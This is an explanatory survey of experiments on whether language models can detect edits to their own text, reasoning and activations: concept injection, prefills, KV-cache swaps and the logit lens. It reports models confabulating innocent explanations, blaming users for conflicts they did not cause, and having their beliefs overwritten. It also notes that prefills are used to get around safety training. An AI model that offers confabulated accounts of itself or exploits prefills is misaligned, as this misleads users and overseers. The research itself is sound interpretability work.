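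Depending on the model, 62% to 97% of replies were incoherent, and 1% to 46% remarked on the odd word. Less than 0.1% of all replies said that a word had been substituted, and no model said so in more than 1.3% of its replies.

When a model did comment, it usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra", stopped, and corrected itself to Canberra. Qwen2.5-72B apologised for having written "Rowboat" and gave the word it had supposedly meant. Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typo in the user's question, although the user had made none. These explanations resemble the split-brain patient's confident ones, except that the models had the odd word in their context.

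The near-zero rate for substitution is weaker evidence against introspection than it appears. A person who found "scarf" in their own sentence would also suspect a slip before suspecting that someone was editing them in real time. The test also interferes with the report, because the software keeps replacing "the" while the model tries to explain what happened. One model did work out that there had been a replacement, but its explanation came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

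Cetoli also measured surprisal, or how improbable the model rated each token, over the eight tokens after each swap and compared it with the average in an untouched answer. Surprisal rose in all 19 models, which he takes as a sign that every model registers the interference internally, whether or not its reply mentions it. The size of the rise did not predict how often a model remarked on the word. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise and flagged 13% of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B had a modest one and flagged 46%.

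The gap between internal disturbance and verbal report seems real, but the disturbance need not involve self-monitoring. A stray "scarf" makes the rest of a sentence harder to predict for any language model that reads it, including one that didn't write it. To show self-monitoring, the experiment would need a condition in which the same damaged text appears in the user's turn.

### Edited reasoning

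A chain of thought is a natural place to look for self-recognition, since the model has just worked through it step by step. Napa and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on difficult science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and altered the reasoning in half the trials. The six kinds of edit ranged from paraphrasing one step to replacing the whole chain with another model's reasoning on the same problem.

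Without a warning that edits were possible, the models did no better than chance. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and the difference from chance was often not statistically significant. This held even for drastic edits. With the second half of the reasoning deleted, most results on the science and general-knowledge questions were indistinguishable from guessing. Overall, the models did no better when asked to report the edit during their reasoning than when asked afterward.

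The researchers then told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked which step it affected. When the edit was an irrelevant step, the models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time on the general-knowledge questions. When the edit deleted or paraphrased one step, accuracy fell to a few percent. Any reader can notice an irrelevant step, whereas noticing a good paraphrase requires knowing the original text.

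In the study's most useful comparison, the researchers repeated the detection test with chains of thought from other models, some edited and some not. Models with special knowledge of their own reasoning should be better at spotting edits to it, but these models were not. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models spot faults in reasoning in general and have no particular insight into their own. The test used 200 general-knowledge questions, so it could easily have missed an advantage of less than about ten percentage points. The researchers suspect that the closed models they could not test would do better.

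### Lower entropy on a model's own text

A model might recognise its own text without saying so. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a sign of this in the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. They used entropy, which measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is the average surprise of the next word, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose that after "The painting hung on the", a model gives "wall" a probability of 0.97 and three other words 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.03 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.61, or about 0.17 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). If the model gave all four words a probability of 0.25, the entropy would be 1.39 nats.

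G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. For Llama-3.1-70B, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so that contrast cannot show self-recognition. In a better test, five models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and then every model read every answer. Each of the five had its lowest entropy on its own answers. One model writing more predictable prose would not explain this result, because the other models should then have had lower entropy on that model's answers than on their own.

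The effect depends on size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew steadily, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. It also depends on training. For OLMo-3 32B, the researchers had checkpoints from each stage:

- The base model, which had only learned to predict text, showed almost no difference between its own writing and other models' writing.
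- After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, entropy was lower on its own text, but only if that text appeared in the assistant's turn.
- After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the difference appeared in the user's turn and in unformatted text as well.
- Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers widened it further.

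The first two stages of this training are enough, which is odd because neither requires the model to learn from text it is writing at the time. G. and Lindsey do not have a full explanation.

One obvious objection is that a model's own text consists of words it found likely. Reading that text back therefore involves few surprises, and a run of unsurprising words could make the model more confident about what comes next. G. and Lindsey find that this accounts for at least part of the effect. They took a fixed context, appended a single word that was more or less likely, and measured the entropy before and after. The results roughly fit a straight line:

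(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H is the entropy before the word, S is how surprising the word was, and H′ is the entropy afterwards. A word more surprising than expected raises the entropy, and a less surprising one lowers it. If the word is exactly as surprising as expected, S equals H and the first term is zero, leaving only β. β was close to zero in the base model and strongly negative in the chat-trained model, but only with chat formatting. As the assistant, the chat-trained model therefore grew more confident even when the words were no more predictable than it should have expected.

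When the researchers pushed the activations towards those that normally follow a surprising word, entropy rose, so the model's internal record of surprise affects its confidence. Low entropy is a sign that text fits the model, and a reader without the weights could not measure it. But calling this "recognition" overstates it, because a memorized poem that the model did not write would presumably also produce few surprises.

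### Style, content, norms or a remembered intention

A model may disown a passage because it is in the wrong voice, makes no sense in context, or breaks rules the model usually follows. The experiments with paraphrases, irrelevant steps and harmful prefills show that each of these cues influences at least some models. An outside reader could use any of the same cues to recognise text that does not fit. The main scores from Nguyen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compare edited trials with unedited ones, so they do not measure how well another model would pick out the same passages.

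The model might also remember what it was going to say. This would be more interesting, because an outside reader can't see an intention that the model never wrote down. G. and Lindsey have some evidence that such intentions exist. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and sampled 50 replies. The chat-trained version named the same few foods repeatedly, while the base version named a wider variety. The same happened with sports, philosophers and five other subjects. The chat-trained model has often more or less settled on a topic before it writes its first word.

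They then began the reply with "Haggis is". The model would have written this anyway if asked to describe haggis, but probably not if asked to think of a food, even though haggis is a good answer and nothing in the text looks out of place. In all eight subjects, the chat-trained model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed the specific one. In the base model it was lower, presumably because naming a topic narrowed down what could follow.

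This fits a stored intention that the prefill contradicts, but it also fits a simpler account in which "Haggis" was an unlikely word at that point and the model carried that information forward. A transcript edit cannot easily separate the two, because a word that departs from the model's plan is usually also one to which the model assigned a low probability. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the stored intention and leave the words alone. Lindsey does this by injecting a concept retroactively, and G. and Lindsey do it by overwriting part of the key-value cache.

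## How concept injection works and what it found

In the simplest use of concept injection, an experimenter edits a model's activations and asks the model about the edit while it is still active. Lindsey published the best-known experiment of this kind, on Anthropic's Claude models, in October 2025. Many later tests on other models borrow his prompt or his method for building concept vectors.

### Making a vector for "bread"

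Lindsey starts with 50 randomly chosen words, such as "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread". For each word, he records the residual stream at one layer just before the model answers a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average recording for 100 other words. This removes what the requests have in common, such as a user wanting information about something.

A real residual stream has thousands of numbers per token, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the recordings at one layer are:

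after "Tell me about bread": (2, 4, 1, 5)

average over the other words: (2, 3, 2, 5)

concept vector v: (0, 1, −1, 0)

The first and last numbers cancel because they have nothing to do with bread in particular. To inject the concept, the software adds a multiple of v to the stream h at the same layer while the model processes a different prompt:

h′ = h + αv

If h is (3, 1, 2, −1) and the injection strength α is 2, the new stream is (3, 3, 0, −1). If α is 8, it is (3, 9, −6, −1). In this made-up example, the added vector has a length of 2.8 at strength 2, which is shorter than the original stream's 3.9. At strength 8, it is almost three times as long as the original stream and overwhelms what the model was computing. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

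Lindsey also made some vectors from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect. For one vector, he recorded the activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control prompt. When he injected this vector, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. He calls these examples cherry-picked because he chose the pairs and the strengths by hand. With the word list, he could run the same test many times without making such choices for each concept.

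Neither method guarantees that a vector represents only the concept it is labelled with. The bread vector comes from when the model is about to talk about bread, so it may encode a tendency to say the word as well as the concept. The rest of the protocol has to account for this.

### Why noticing has to come before naming

The user first tells the model that they study the internal workings of language models and can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that half the trials will contain a thought about a specific word. After a fixed "Ok." from the model, the user writes "Trial 1" and asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?" The injection starts at the line break before "Trial 1" and continues through every token of the reply.

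Naming the injected concept would be little evidence of introspection on its own. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which adding a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge to the model's activations made it talk about the bridge incessantly. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of Lindsey's work, notes that this model did not seem aware of its obsession until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly. A bread vector could likewise make a model mention bread before the model was aware of anything unusual.

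The yes-or-no question guards against this, because steering a model towards "bread" does not in itself steer it towards answering "yes". Lindsey considers the "yes" the interesting part. It is unsurprising that a model talks about the concept after noticing the injection, because steered models do that anyway.

The vector might also make "yes" more likely without the model having detected anything, if it makes any reply that will eventually lead to the word "bread" more likely. Under the original prompt, "yes" leads to naming a concept and "no" ends the matter. Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so both answers gave it a chance to mention bread. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials. A sample that small could hide a modest drop, but the rate should have fallen much further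 if this effect had produced most of the successes.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent and claimed to notice an injected thought before naming the right concept, or in the same phrase. If the concept was bread, for example, the grader had to reject a reply that denied any injection, mentioned bread and then reversed the denial. It also had to reject replies that began with the word "bread" and replies such as "Yes, I detect a bread", which suggest a physical object.

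The instructions are in one respect looser than the reasoning behind them. They list "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the word as an acceptable reply. A model could begin that sentence naturally and the vector could then supply the ending, as happens in Lindsey's own example of a model that says it is thinking about love. This probably has little effect on the results, because in all the successful replies he prints from this test, the model says it noticed or detected something.

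### About one trial in five

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, choosing a concept at random each time. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. The production models (the versions Anthropic offers to customers) made no false claims of an injection in 100 control trials.

Ten successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many combinations also tends to exaggerate performance, since the best result is often partly luck. The 18% from the reworded prompt suggests that luck did not add much. The false positive rate is uncertain too, because a model that made false claims in 3% of control trials would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none in 100. But a 3% false positive rate could not plausibly produce ten successes in 50 trials, especially since a success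 also required naming the right concept.

The low detection rate and lack of false positives also show that these models have a high threshold for answering "yes". The prompt tells the model that half of the trials contain an injection, yet Opus 4.1 never answers "yes" when there is none. The models might therefore have information about many injections that they do not report.

Training after the initial stage of text prediction, known as post-training, seems to affect that threshold. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" variants of the Claude models, which share the same pretrained base but went through post-training designed to avoid refusals. Some older production models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and their helpful-only versions did better. Other helpful-only models claimed injections in many control trials. Lindsey therefore scored each model as

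net performance = rate of correct detection and naming − false positive rate

The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 all scored clearly above zero.

None of the base models, which have had no post-training, scored above zero. They often claimed an injection in control trials, where nothing was injected. A base model could still be sensitive to injections without scoring above zero, because the score subtracts every false claim but adds only claims that name the right concept. For example, a base model that claims an injection in 60% of injected trials and 40% of controls, but names the right concept in only 15% of the injected ones, would score 15 − 40 = −25 points, even though the injection affected its answers. However, work on open-weight models supports the conclusion that base models are insensitive to injections. Macar, a co-first author of a 2026 study on the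 mechanisms behind these reports, writes that the ability to detect them is absent in base models and emerges during post-training.

Anthropic suggests that introspection may improve as models become more capable, because Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study and did best. The evidence for this trend is thin, because these two are successive versions of one model, and performance did not strongly track capability among the others. Lindsey acknowledges that the Claude models differ in too many ways for him to say what caused the differences in their scores.

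### Strength and layer

Anthropic describes a "sweet spot" for injection strength. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well for Opus 4.1, though the best value depended on the concept.

At low strengths, the model usually says it detects nothing, perhaps because the vector is too weak to notice. But the model also misses some concepts at strengths that are sufficient for others, and Lindsey suspects these misses are real failures of introspection. That inference is a little uncertain because the strength, α, is only a multiplier, so the same α changes the activations more when the concept vector is longer.

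In the clearest failures, the injection visibly affects the reply, but the model still denies detecting it. With the "ocean" vector, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Lindsey allows that something else, such as a tendency to refuse, may have masked an introspective process here.

At high injection strengths, the concept dominates the model's replies. The "dust" vector made the model describe a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one. With "vegetables", it wrote as if it could eat, stating that fruits and vegetables were good for it. With "poetry", it wrote about poetry instead of answering the question. Stronger injections often produced garbled text. Lindsey calls this "brain damage", and these replies do not count as detections even when they mention the injected concept.

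Success depended on the injection's layer as much as on its strength. In Opus 4.1, it peaked at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and was much lower elsewhere. Other models usually did best in their latter half, sometimes with a less pronounced peak. When Lindsey injected the concept into even later layers, the model sometimes mentioned it without reporting an injection, or noticed the injection only after saying the word. With "amphitheaters", for instance, it denied any injection, began to describe its mental state as feeling like its "typical amphitheaters", stopped because that was odd, and then reported an injected thought. A plausible reason is that a late injection still changes the next word but leaves too few layers for the model to detect anything unusual.

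The peak is hard to interpret because Lindsey takes the vector from the same layer he injects it into. A layer may do well because it represents concepts clearly, because the layers above it are good at using an unexpected concept, or both. The layer two-thirds of the way through the model also worked best in his test of whether Opus 4.1 can tell injected thoughts from text, but his prefill experiment worked best slightly past the halfway point. He concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to introspect.

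Lindsey also compared results for famous people, countries, concrete nouns, abstract nouns and verbs, using 50 vectors for each category. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice", "betrayal" and "tradition", and had some success in every category.

### Other questions and other vectors

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything, either directly or by making it less confident in "no". To check this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose right answer was "no". Half were about facts, such as whether Australia is larger than Asia, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The injections did not increase the rate of "yes" answers. The answers became incoherent at high strengths, but not at strength 2.

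This control rules out a large general push towards "yes", but it could miss a small one. A model presumably assigns a very low probability to Australia being larger than Asia, so a small push would not change its answer. The same push could change its answer about whether a thought has been injected, which is much less certain, especially when the prompt states that injection happens half the time. The published results for this control cover only Opus 4.1.

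Lindsey also injected random vectors, which worked less well than concept vectors of the same length. This suggests that the model was not reacting only to the size of the disturbance. Random vectors had no effect on detection until they were as long as a concept vector injected at strength 8, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. This test was easier than the one on which Opus 4.1 scored 20%, because a random vector has no concept for the model to name.

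The direction of an edit therefore matters, but it apparently does not have to correspond to a recognisable concept. Lindsey also subtracted the concept vectors instead of adding them. In the four-number example, this means injecting (0, −1, 1, 0), which does not represent any obvious opposite of bread. At strength 4, these negated vectors worked about as well as the originals. The words the model offered for random and negated vectors followed no clear pattern and included "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up, although it may have detected that something was there.

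He speculates that the model has some kind of anomaly detector that responds when activations differ from what the context would normally produce. What counts as normal depends on the prompt, so the detector could not use one fixed standard. It would also need to be more sensitive in some directions than in others, which would explain why the model detects random vectors so poorly. Training never exposed the Claude models to concept injection, so if they have such a detector, it must have developed for another purpose. He did not look for it inside the models, and this explanation remains a guess.

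### Asking without explaining the experiment

The original prompt tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept at the best layer and strength 2 raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials. But only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model was aware of the concept. When "amphitheaters" was injected, the model described concert halls made of "pure cognitive structure", and when "memories" was injected, it said that something was happening with memory.

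An increase from 20% to 42% is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have noticed a disturbance without being able to describe it, or the injection may have made it more likely to agree with a vague question. The replies don't show which. Lindsey thinks that explaining the experiment improves detection and that some of the ability may remain without the explanation, though two suggestive replies in 50 are weak evidence that it does.

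He also asked open-ended questions such as "What are you thinking about?", adding the vector at every token position, including those in the user's question. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were much more likely than the other models to say they were thinking about the injected concept. These successes are weaker evidence than those on the original task, because an impulse to say the word is enough to produce them.

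### What a successful reply establishes

A model that correctly detects and names an injected concept usually says much more in its reply. After Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought about constellations, then added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly, as if someone had just "turned on" the concept. Other replies describe a thought as too intense or as standing out unnaturally.

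The experimenter knows whether a concept was injected and which one, and can check those two parts of the reply. Nobody knows whether Orion was active in the model in any way, or what it would mean for a concept to feel turned on. The prompt mentions injecting thoughts into the model's mind, which may well have suggested the language of intrusion. In the examples with hand-picked vectors, the model sometimes claimed an emotional reaction, for instance to the vectors for "shutdown" and "appreciation". Lindsey warns that such details may be confabulated, even when the reply detects and names the concept correctly.

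Correctly detecting an injected concept doesn't show that the rest of a model's report is accurate. If a model says "Yes, I notice something about constellations, and it feels artificially placed," the experiment supports the first half of the statement but provides no evidence about how anything felt. A reader would naturally take the whole statement as one observation.

### Newer Claude models

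These results come from 2025 models that Anthropic has since replaced. Lindsey finished the experiments before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by September 2026 Anthropic was publishing safety assessments of a much later model, Mythos 5.1. The 20% figure is therefore not an estimate for current models, which may detect injections more or less often.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in 2026, adapts the test to Sonnet 4.5 but does not measure detection, because the researchers write the claim of having detected a thought into the model's reply and let the model supply only the concept. When nothing is injected, the model's most likely answer is "elephant". This was also one of the two most common false answers from the helpful-only version of Opus 4 in Lindsey's control trials, which suggests that Claude models tend to make the same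 guesses when no concept has been injected.

When the researchers injected a concept during the user's turn, Sonnet 4.5 named it in most trials. With "lightning" injected, the model said the word only where its sentence called for the name of the thought, not earlier in the reply. So the vector did more than make "lightning" uniformly more likely throughout the reply. But the researchers had supplied the "yes", so the experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 would have noticed the injection.

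The study also analyzed the kind of vector Lindsey used. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found a direction in activation space that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word at some point. They split each "Tell me about" vector into a part built from 16 of these directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. But when the researchers scaled the two parts to the same size and injected them separately, the first part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure word directions did. The remainder rarely did so, even at strengths several times higher.

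Most of what an experimenter injects as "bread" therefore seems to contribute little to the model's ability to name bread. This lends some support to Lindsey's worry that his vectors carry meanings he did not intend. The remaining 93% might still help a model detect that something is wrong, but testing this would require letting the model answer the yes-or-no question itself.

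## Editing earlier activations to test memory of past states

When Claude Opus 4.1 finds "bread" in its own reply to a sentence about a painting, it usually says the word was an accident. It could reach this conclusion by rereading the sentence and inferring that it would have said something like "frame", or by checking what it had been about to say before "bread" appeared. The second method would be a form of memory that someone reading only the transcript couldn't use.

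### Recomputing and consulting

Lindsey treats these routes as the ends of a spectrum, because a model can draw on anything between the raw input and its finished prediction.

Both routes use the key-value cache, since the model does not process the painting sentence a second time. Entries from the lowest layers stay close to the words, while those from higher layers reflect the model's interpretation of them and, at the last position before the reply, include its prediction of the next word. The model can recompute a result from the sentence's low-layer entries or consult a higher-layer entry that already contains it.

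A transcript edit cannot show whether a model is using a stored prediction or a fresh one, because both depend on the text. Either prediction leads to the answer "accident" if "bread" follows the painting sentence, and "intended" if "frame" does. Sometimes a model needs neither prediction. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the models that disowned harmful prefills mostly cited safety or refusal rules, which a model can apply without considering what it would otherwise have said.

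### Injecting the word before it appears

Lindsey tried to separate the routes by combining the two kinds of edit. In the painting set-up, the experimenter prefills an unrelated word as the answer and then asks whether the model meant to say it. On some trials, the experimenter also injects the concept vector for that word, but only at the tokens of the sentence. These vectors are recorded when the model is about to talk about the concept, so they should resemble an intention to say the word. If Opus 4.1 checks its replies against stored intentions, injecting the "bread" vector should make it accept a prefilled "bread" as intended.

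He used 50 random sentence-word pairs and varied the layer and the injection strength (from 1 to 16). The apology rate is the share of trials in which the model called the word accidental or unintended. Claude Sonnet 4 judged this from at most the first 20 tokens of each reply.

| Condition | Where the vector goes | Result in Opus 4.1 | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Nowhere | The model typically disowns the word | The usual apology rate |
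| Matching concept, before the prefill | The sentence | The apology rate falls, within a limited range of layers | Whether an earlier state affects the verdict |
| Random other concept, before the prefill | The sentence | More apologies than with the matching concept | Whether any injection would do |
| Matching concept, after the prefill | The user's follow-up question | No similar fall | Whether the concept only needs to be active when the model answers |

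The last condition is a good control. If an active representation of bread were enough to make the model accept the word, injecting the vector during the follow-up question should work at least as well, because the vector is then active closer to the answer. The random concepts control for the possibility that disturbing the model makes it more agreeable.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one. Lindsey ran two baselines, one with no injection and one with a random concept injected, and measured each model's reduction in apologies from the lower of the two. This makes the measured reduction smaller. He also used the best layer and injection strength for each model, which tends to exaggerate the effect.

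The explanations that came with the accepted words were confabulated. In one of Lindsey's examples, Opus 4.1 claimed that it had meant to say "bread", gave a reason, and then retracted the reason as bizarre. In another, the invented reason was plausible enough for the model to assert it confidently. Lindsey counts both replies as acceptances, so a claim that the model later retracts still lowers the apology rate.

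He suggests a possible mechanism in which attention heads compare a word with what the model had predicted. The query would represent the word in the transcript, the key would represent the output the model had intended, and a poor match would mark the word as not the model's own. He calls these "concordance heads". Training might well produce something like them, because knowing whether recent words were predictable helps a model predict the next ones. The same comparison would also help a model trained as an assistant spot prefills, which people often use to get around safety training.

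The layer results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The injection worked best slightly past the halfway point of Opus 4.1 and did not work at the higher layer where the model is best at reporting injected concepts. Yet when Lindsey injected at that higher layer and let the model answer the same opening question freely, it often gave a word related to the injected concept. An edit at that layer can therefore change what Opus 4.1 says comes to mind without making it accept the matching prefill.

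The difference may arise because attention at a given layer reads only the keys and values from that layer. If the model checks the prefill around its middle layers, an edit made in higher layers cannot affect the check. The check also could not use the model's final prediction, which forms in the upper layers. It would have to use some earlier representation, perhaps one that roughly encodes the relevant topics. This explanation is inferred from the architecture, and nobody has traced the computation in Opus 4.1.

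### Swapping the cached question after the reply

G. and Lindsey edited the cache directly, in Llama-3.1-70B. They reused their eight pairs of open and specific requests, such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis", matched for token length. In a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), they told the model there was a 50% chance researchers had written the start of its reply. The model had to answer the request, check its answer for signs of this, such as an abrupt change of style, and end with "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

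Once the answer was complete, the software overwrote the stored entries for the user's message with those from the paired prompt. For every token j in the message, and at every layer:

(k_j, v_j) → (k′_j, v′_j)

Here k and v are the key and value from the prompt the model answered, and k′ and v′ are those from the paired prompt. The swap left the entries for the reply unchanged and could happen as late as the start of the model's self-analysis.

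In one version, Llama chose a food freely and would normally have correctly answered "not prefilled". The researchers swapped in the entries from "Describe haggis". In each of the eight domains, which included sports, philosophers and inventions, swapping at one or more of the moments tried produced a false "prefilled" verdict. Trying several moments gave each domain several chances to produce this result. Swapping from the first token of the reply worked in only five domains, which is hard to reconcile with G. and Lindsey's statement that any moment in the range flips the verdict.

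In the other version, they began the reply to "Think of a food" with "Haggis is". They restricted this test to the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection. Before the swap, the model gave the "prefilled" verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Swapping in the entries from "Describe haggis" lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements. Five domains in one model is a small test, but changes this large are unlikely to be noise.

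The late swap rules out one kind of memory, in which the model detects that "Haggis" is not its own word when the word arrives and stores that result. The stored result would be in the entries for the reply, which the swap doesn't change, so the model should still have output "prefilled". It didn't, so its answer must depend mostly on a comparison it makes when it begins to analyse its reply.

G. and Lindsey also tested whether the comparison runs through the model's internal record of surprise. At each layer, they computed the output of attention with the original entries and with the swapped ones, and took the difference:

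Δ = output with swapped entries − output with original entries

They then split Δ into a component along the directions that track surprise and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the first component left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect of the swap. The verdict therefore seems to depend on a different mechanism from the one behind the lower entropy that models show on their own text.

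### A remembered intention or a different question

G. and Lindsey consider these results consistent with a model that stores its intention at the user's tokens and compares it with the reply. But the swap changes more than an intention, because the new entries are the ones the cache would contain if the user had written "Describe haggis". After the swap, the model can access the original request only through traces left in the reply's entries. The transcript still reads "Think of a food", but for the model, the experiment is very close to a transcript edit.

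A model with no memory of its intentions could give the same verdicts. Suppose it chose to write about pizza but now reads the request as "Describe haggis". A reply about pizza would look wrong, so "prefilled" would be a sensible guess, while a reply beginning with "Haggis is" would not look wrong. A person who saw only the altered conversation would reach the same conclusions. This argument is based on how the cache works, not on an experiment. G. and Lindsey do not report asking the model which request it had answered, so the objection remains open.

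Lindsey's injection is less exposed to this problem because he checked whether it had overwritten the sentence. In separate trials with the same kind of injection, he told the model to repeat the sentence and counted a success only if its reply contained the exact wording. Opus 4.1 can repeat the sentence at moderate injection strengths over a range of layers, even though it names the injected concept when asked what it is thinking about.

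But correct copying doesn't show that the model understands the sentence as it did before. Lindsey suggests that copying may depend on attention heads in early layers, while reports about "thoughts" depend on later ones. An injection about midway through the layers could leave the words intact and still make the scene seem related to bread. "Bread" would then fit the context, and a model that recomputed its answer from the altered context would accept the word without drawing on any earlier intention. The random-concept control doesn't rule this out, because a vector for "trumpets" would not make "bread" fit.

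There is some evidence that activation edits can change what a model takes its input to be. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked six open reasoning models for a haiku on one topic while injecting activations for another at the last few tokens of the prompt. Ou took these activations from the same model as it prepared to write about the other topic. For example, the prompt might ask for a haiku about a cellphone while the injected activations were for quarks. When Ou made the models quote the request word for word, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic.

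In a variant, Ou applied the injection only to the instruction to quote the request, leaving the request and a warning that named the true topic untouched. The model still misquoted the request in 7 of 8 cases. When given a warning, some models blamed the user for the conflict. One reasoned that the user "probably wanted blockchain but wrote mitochondria by mistake", although the topic in the prompt was blockchain and the injected topic was mitochondria.

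Ou calls this an overwritten belief about the request. A strong remaining push to say "quark" might explain some of the misquotation, although the models also reasoned and wrote about the injected topic. The edits also covered a range of layers and differed from Lindsey's single-layer concept vectors, and the paper is a single-author preprint, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.1 misread the painting sentence. But it shows that an activation edit can make a model wrong about its own input while the text stays the same, and experiments like these therefore need to check for this error.

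Several controls would help to separate a remembered intention from a changed reading. None of them is part of the published designs.

- After swapping the cache, the experimenter could ask Llama to repeat the user's request. An answer of "Describe haggis" would support the simpler explanation. Ou's variant shows that a wrong quotation can have other causes, so a correct one would be more informative.
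- The experimenter could ask whether the reply is a sensible answer to the request, without asking who wrote it. In Lindsey's design, the question would be whether "bread" is a natural response to the line for some other reader. If the edit changes this judgement as much as it changes the model's claim of intent, the model is probably judging fit.
- The donor entries could come from a prompt with the same words. An earlier line in the donor conversation could make haggis the likely choice, and the experimenter would then copy only the entries for "Think of a food". The wording would stay the same while the model's leaning changed. Those entries might also carry information about the earlier line, so this would still need the first check.

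The blogger kindgracekind objects that injected representations might affect the later report even if they have nothing to do with the original behaviour. Lindsey's experiment shows that altering an earlier state can change the model's verdict, but not that the real earlier state makes the model call "bread" an accident when nothing has been injected. To test that, an experimenter could remove the stored prediction of "frame" and see whether the model still calls "bread" an accident. If it does, recomputing the prediction is enough to produce the verdict.

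The blogger proposes avoiding activation edits. One idea is to let a model write text after a few extra spaces, remove the spaces, and see whether the model becomes worse at spotting insertions. This would shift the positions of the words without changing the words themselves. It would probably be a weak test, because the model recomputes its predictions for every word in the shortened text. If the new predictions are close to the old ones, there is no mismatch for the model to notice.

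### Traces of an injection that has ended

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the simpler question of whether a model can use information about an earlier state at all when that information appears nowhere in the text. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers, by adding a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 during a fixed opening exchange and removing it before the user asked about it. They prefilled the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

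Recomputing from the words would give the same answer with and without an injection, because the transcript is identical.

The difference depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. With only a description of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states through the cache, and that included the abstract of Lindsey's study, raised the probability to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. The document barely raised the false positive rate, so it did more than make the model generally more likely to answer "yes". Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this description of the experiment.

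The same document had different effects on other models. Qwen2.5-72B's balanced accuracy rose from about 55% to 88.6%, but the model also did well with documents on unrelated subjects. Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, largely because its false positive rate rose to 97%. So an informative prompt doesn't reliably bring out the ability.

The researchers ran two kinds of control to test whether injection disturbed the model's answers in general. Random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points over 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors. On control questions, the probability of "yes" changed by less than 0.2 points when the answer was obvious, but by up to 25.8 points when the question confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, it changed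 more for the confusing questions than for the question about injection. Some of the "yes" answers about injection may therefore come from a general effect on uncertain answers.

### Looking for the answer before the final layer

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked inside the model with the logit lens. This method takes the step that normally turns the top of the residual stream into token probabilities and applies it to the stream at a lower layer:

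probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(U h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, U is the fixed matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The result is a rough estimate of what the model would predict if its remaining layers did nothing.

The "yes" signal appeared around layer 48, some layers after the injection. It was strongest at about layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The model can therefore carry information about an injection that mostly doesn't show in its answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage such claims, or that the model defaults to "no" on such an unusual question, but they did not test either explanation. A "yes" at layer 60 is also only an intermediate result, and later layers may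 correct a wrong guess as well as suppress a right one.

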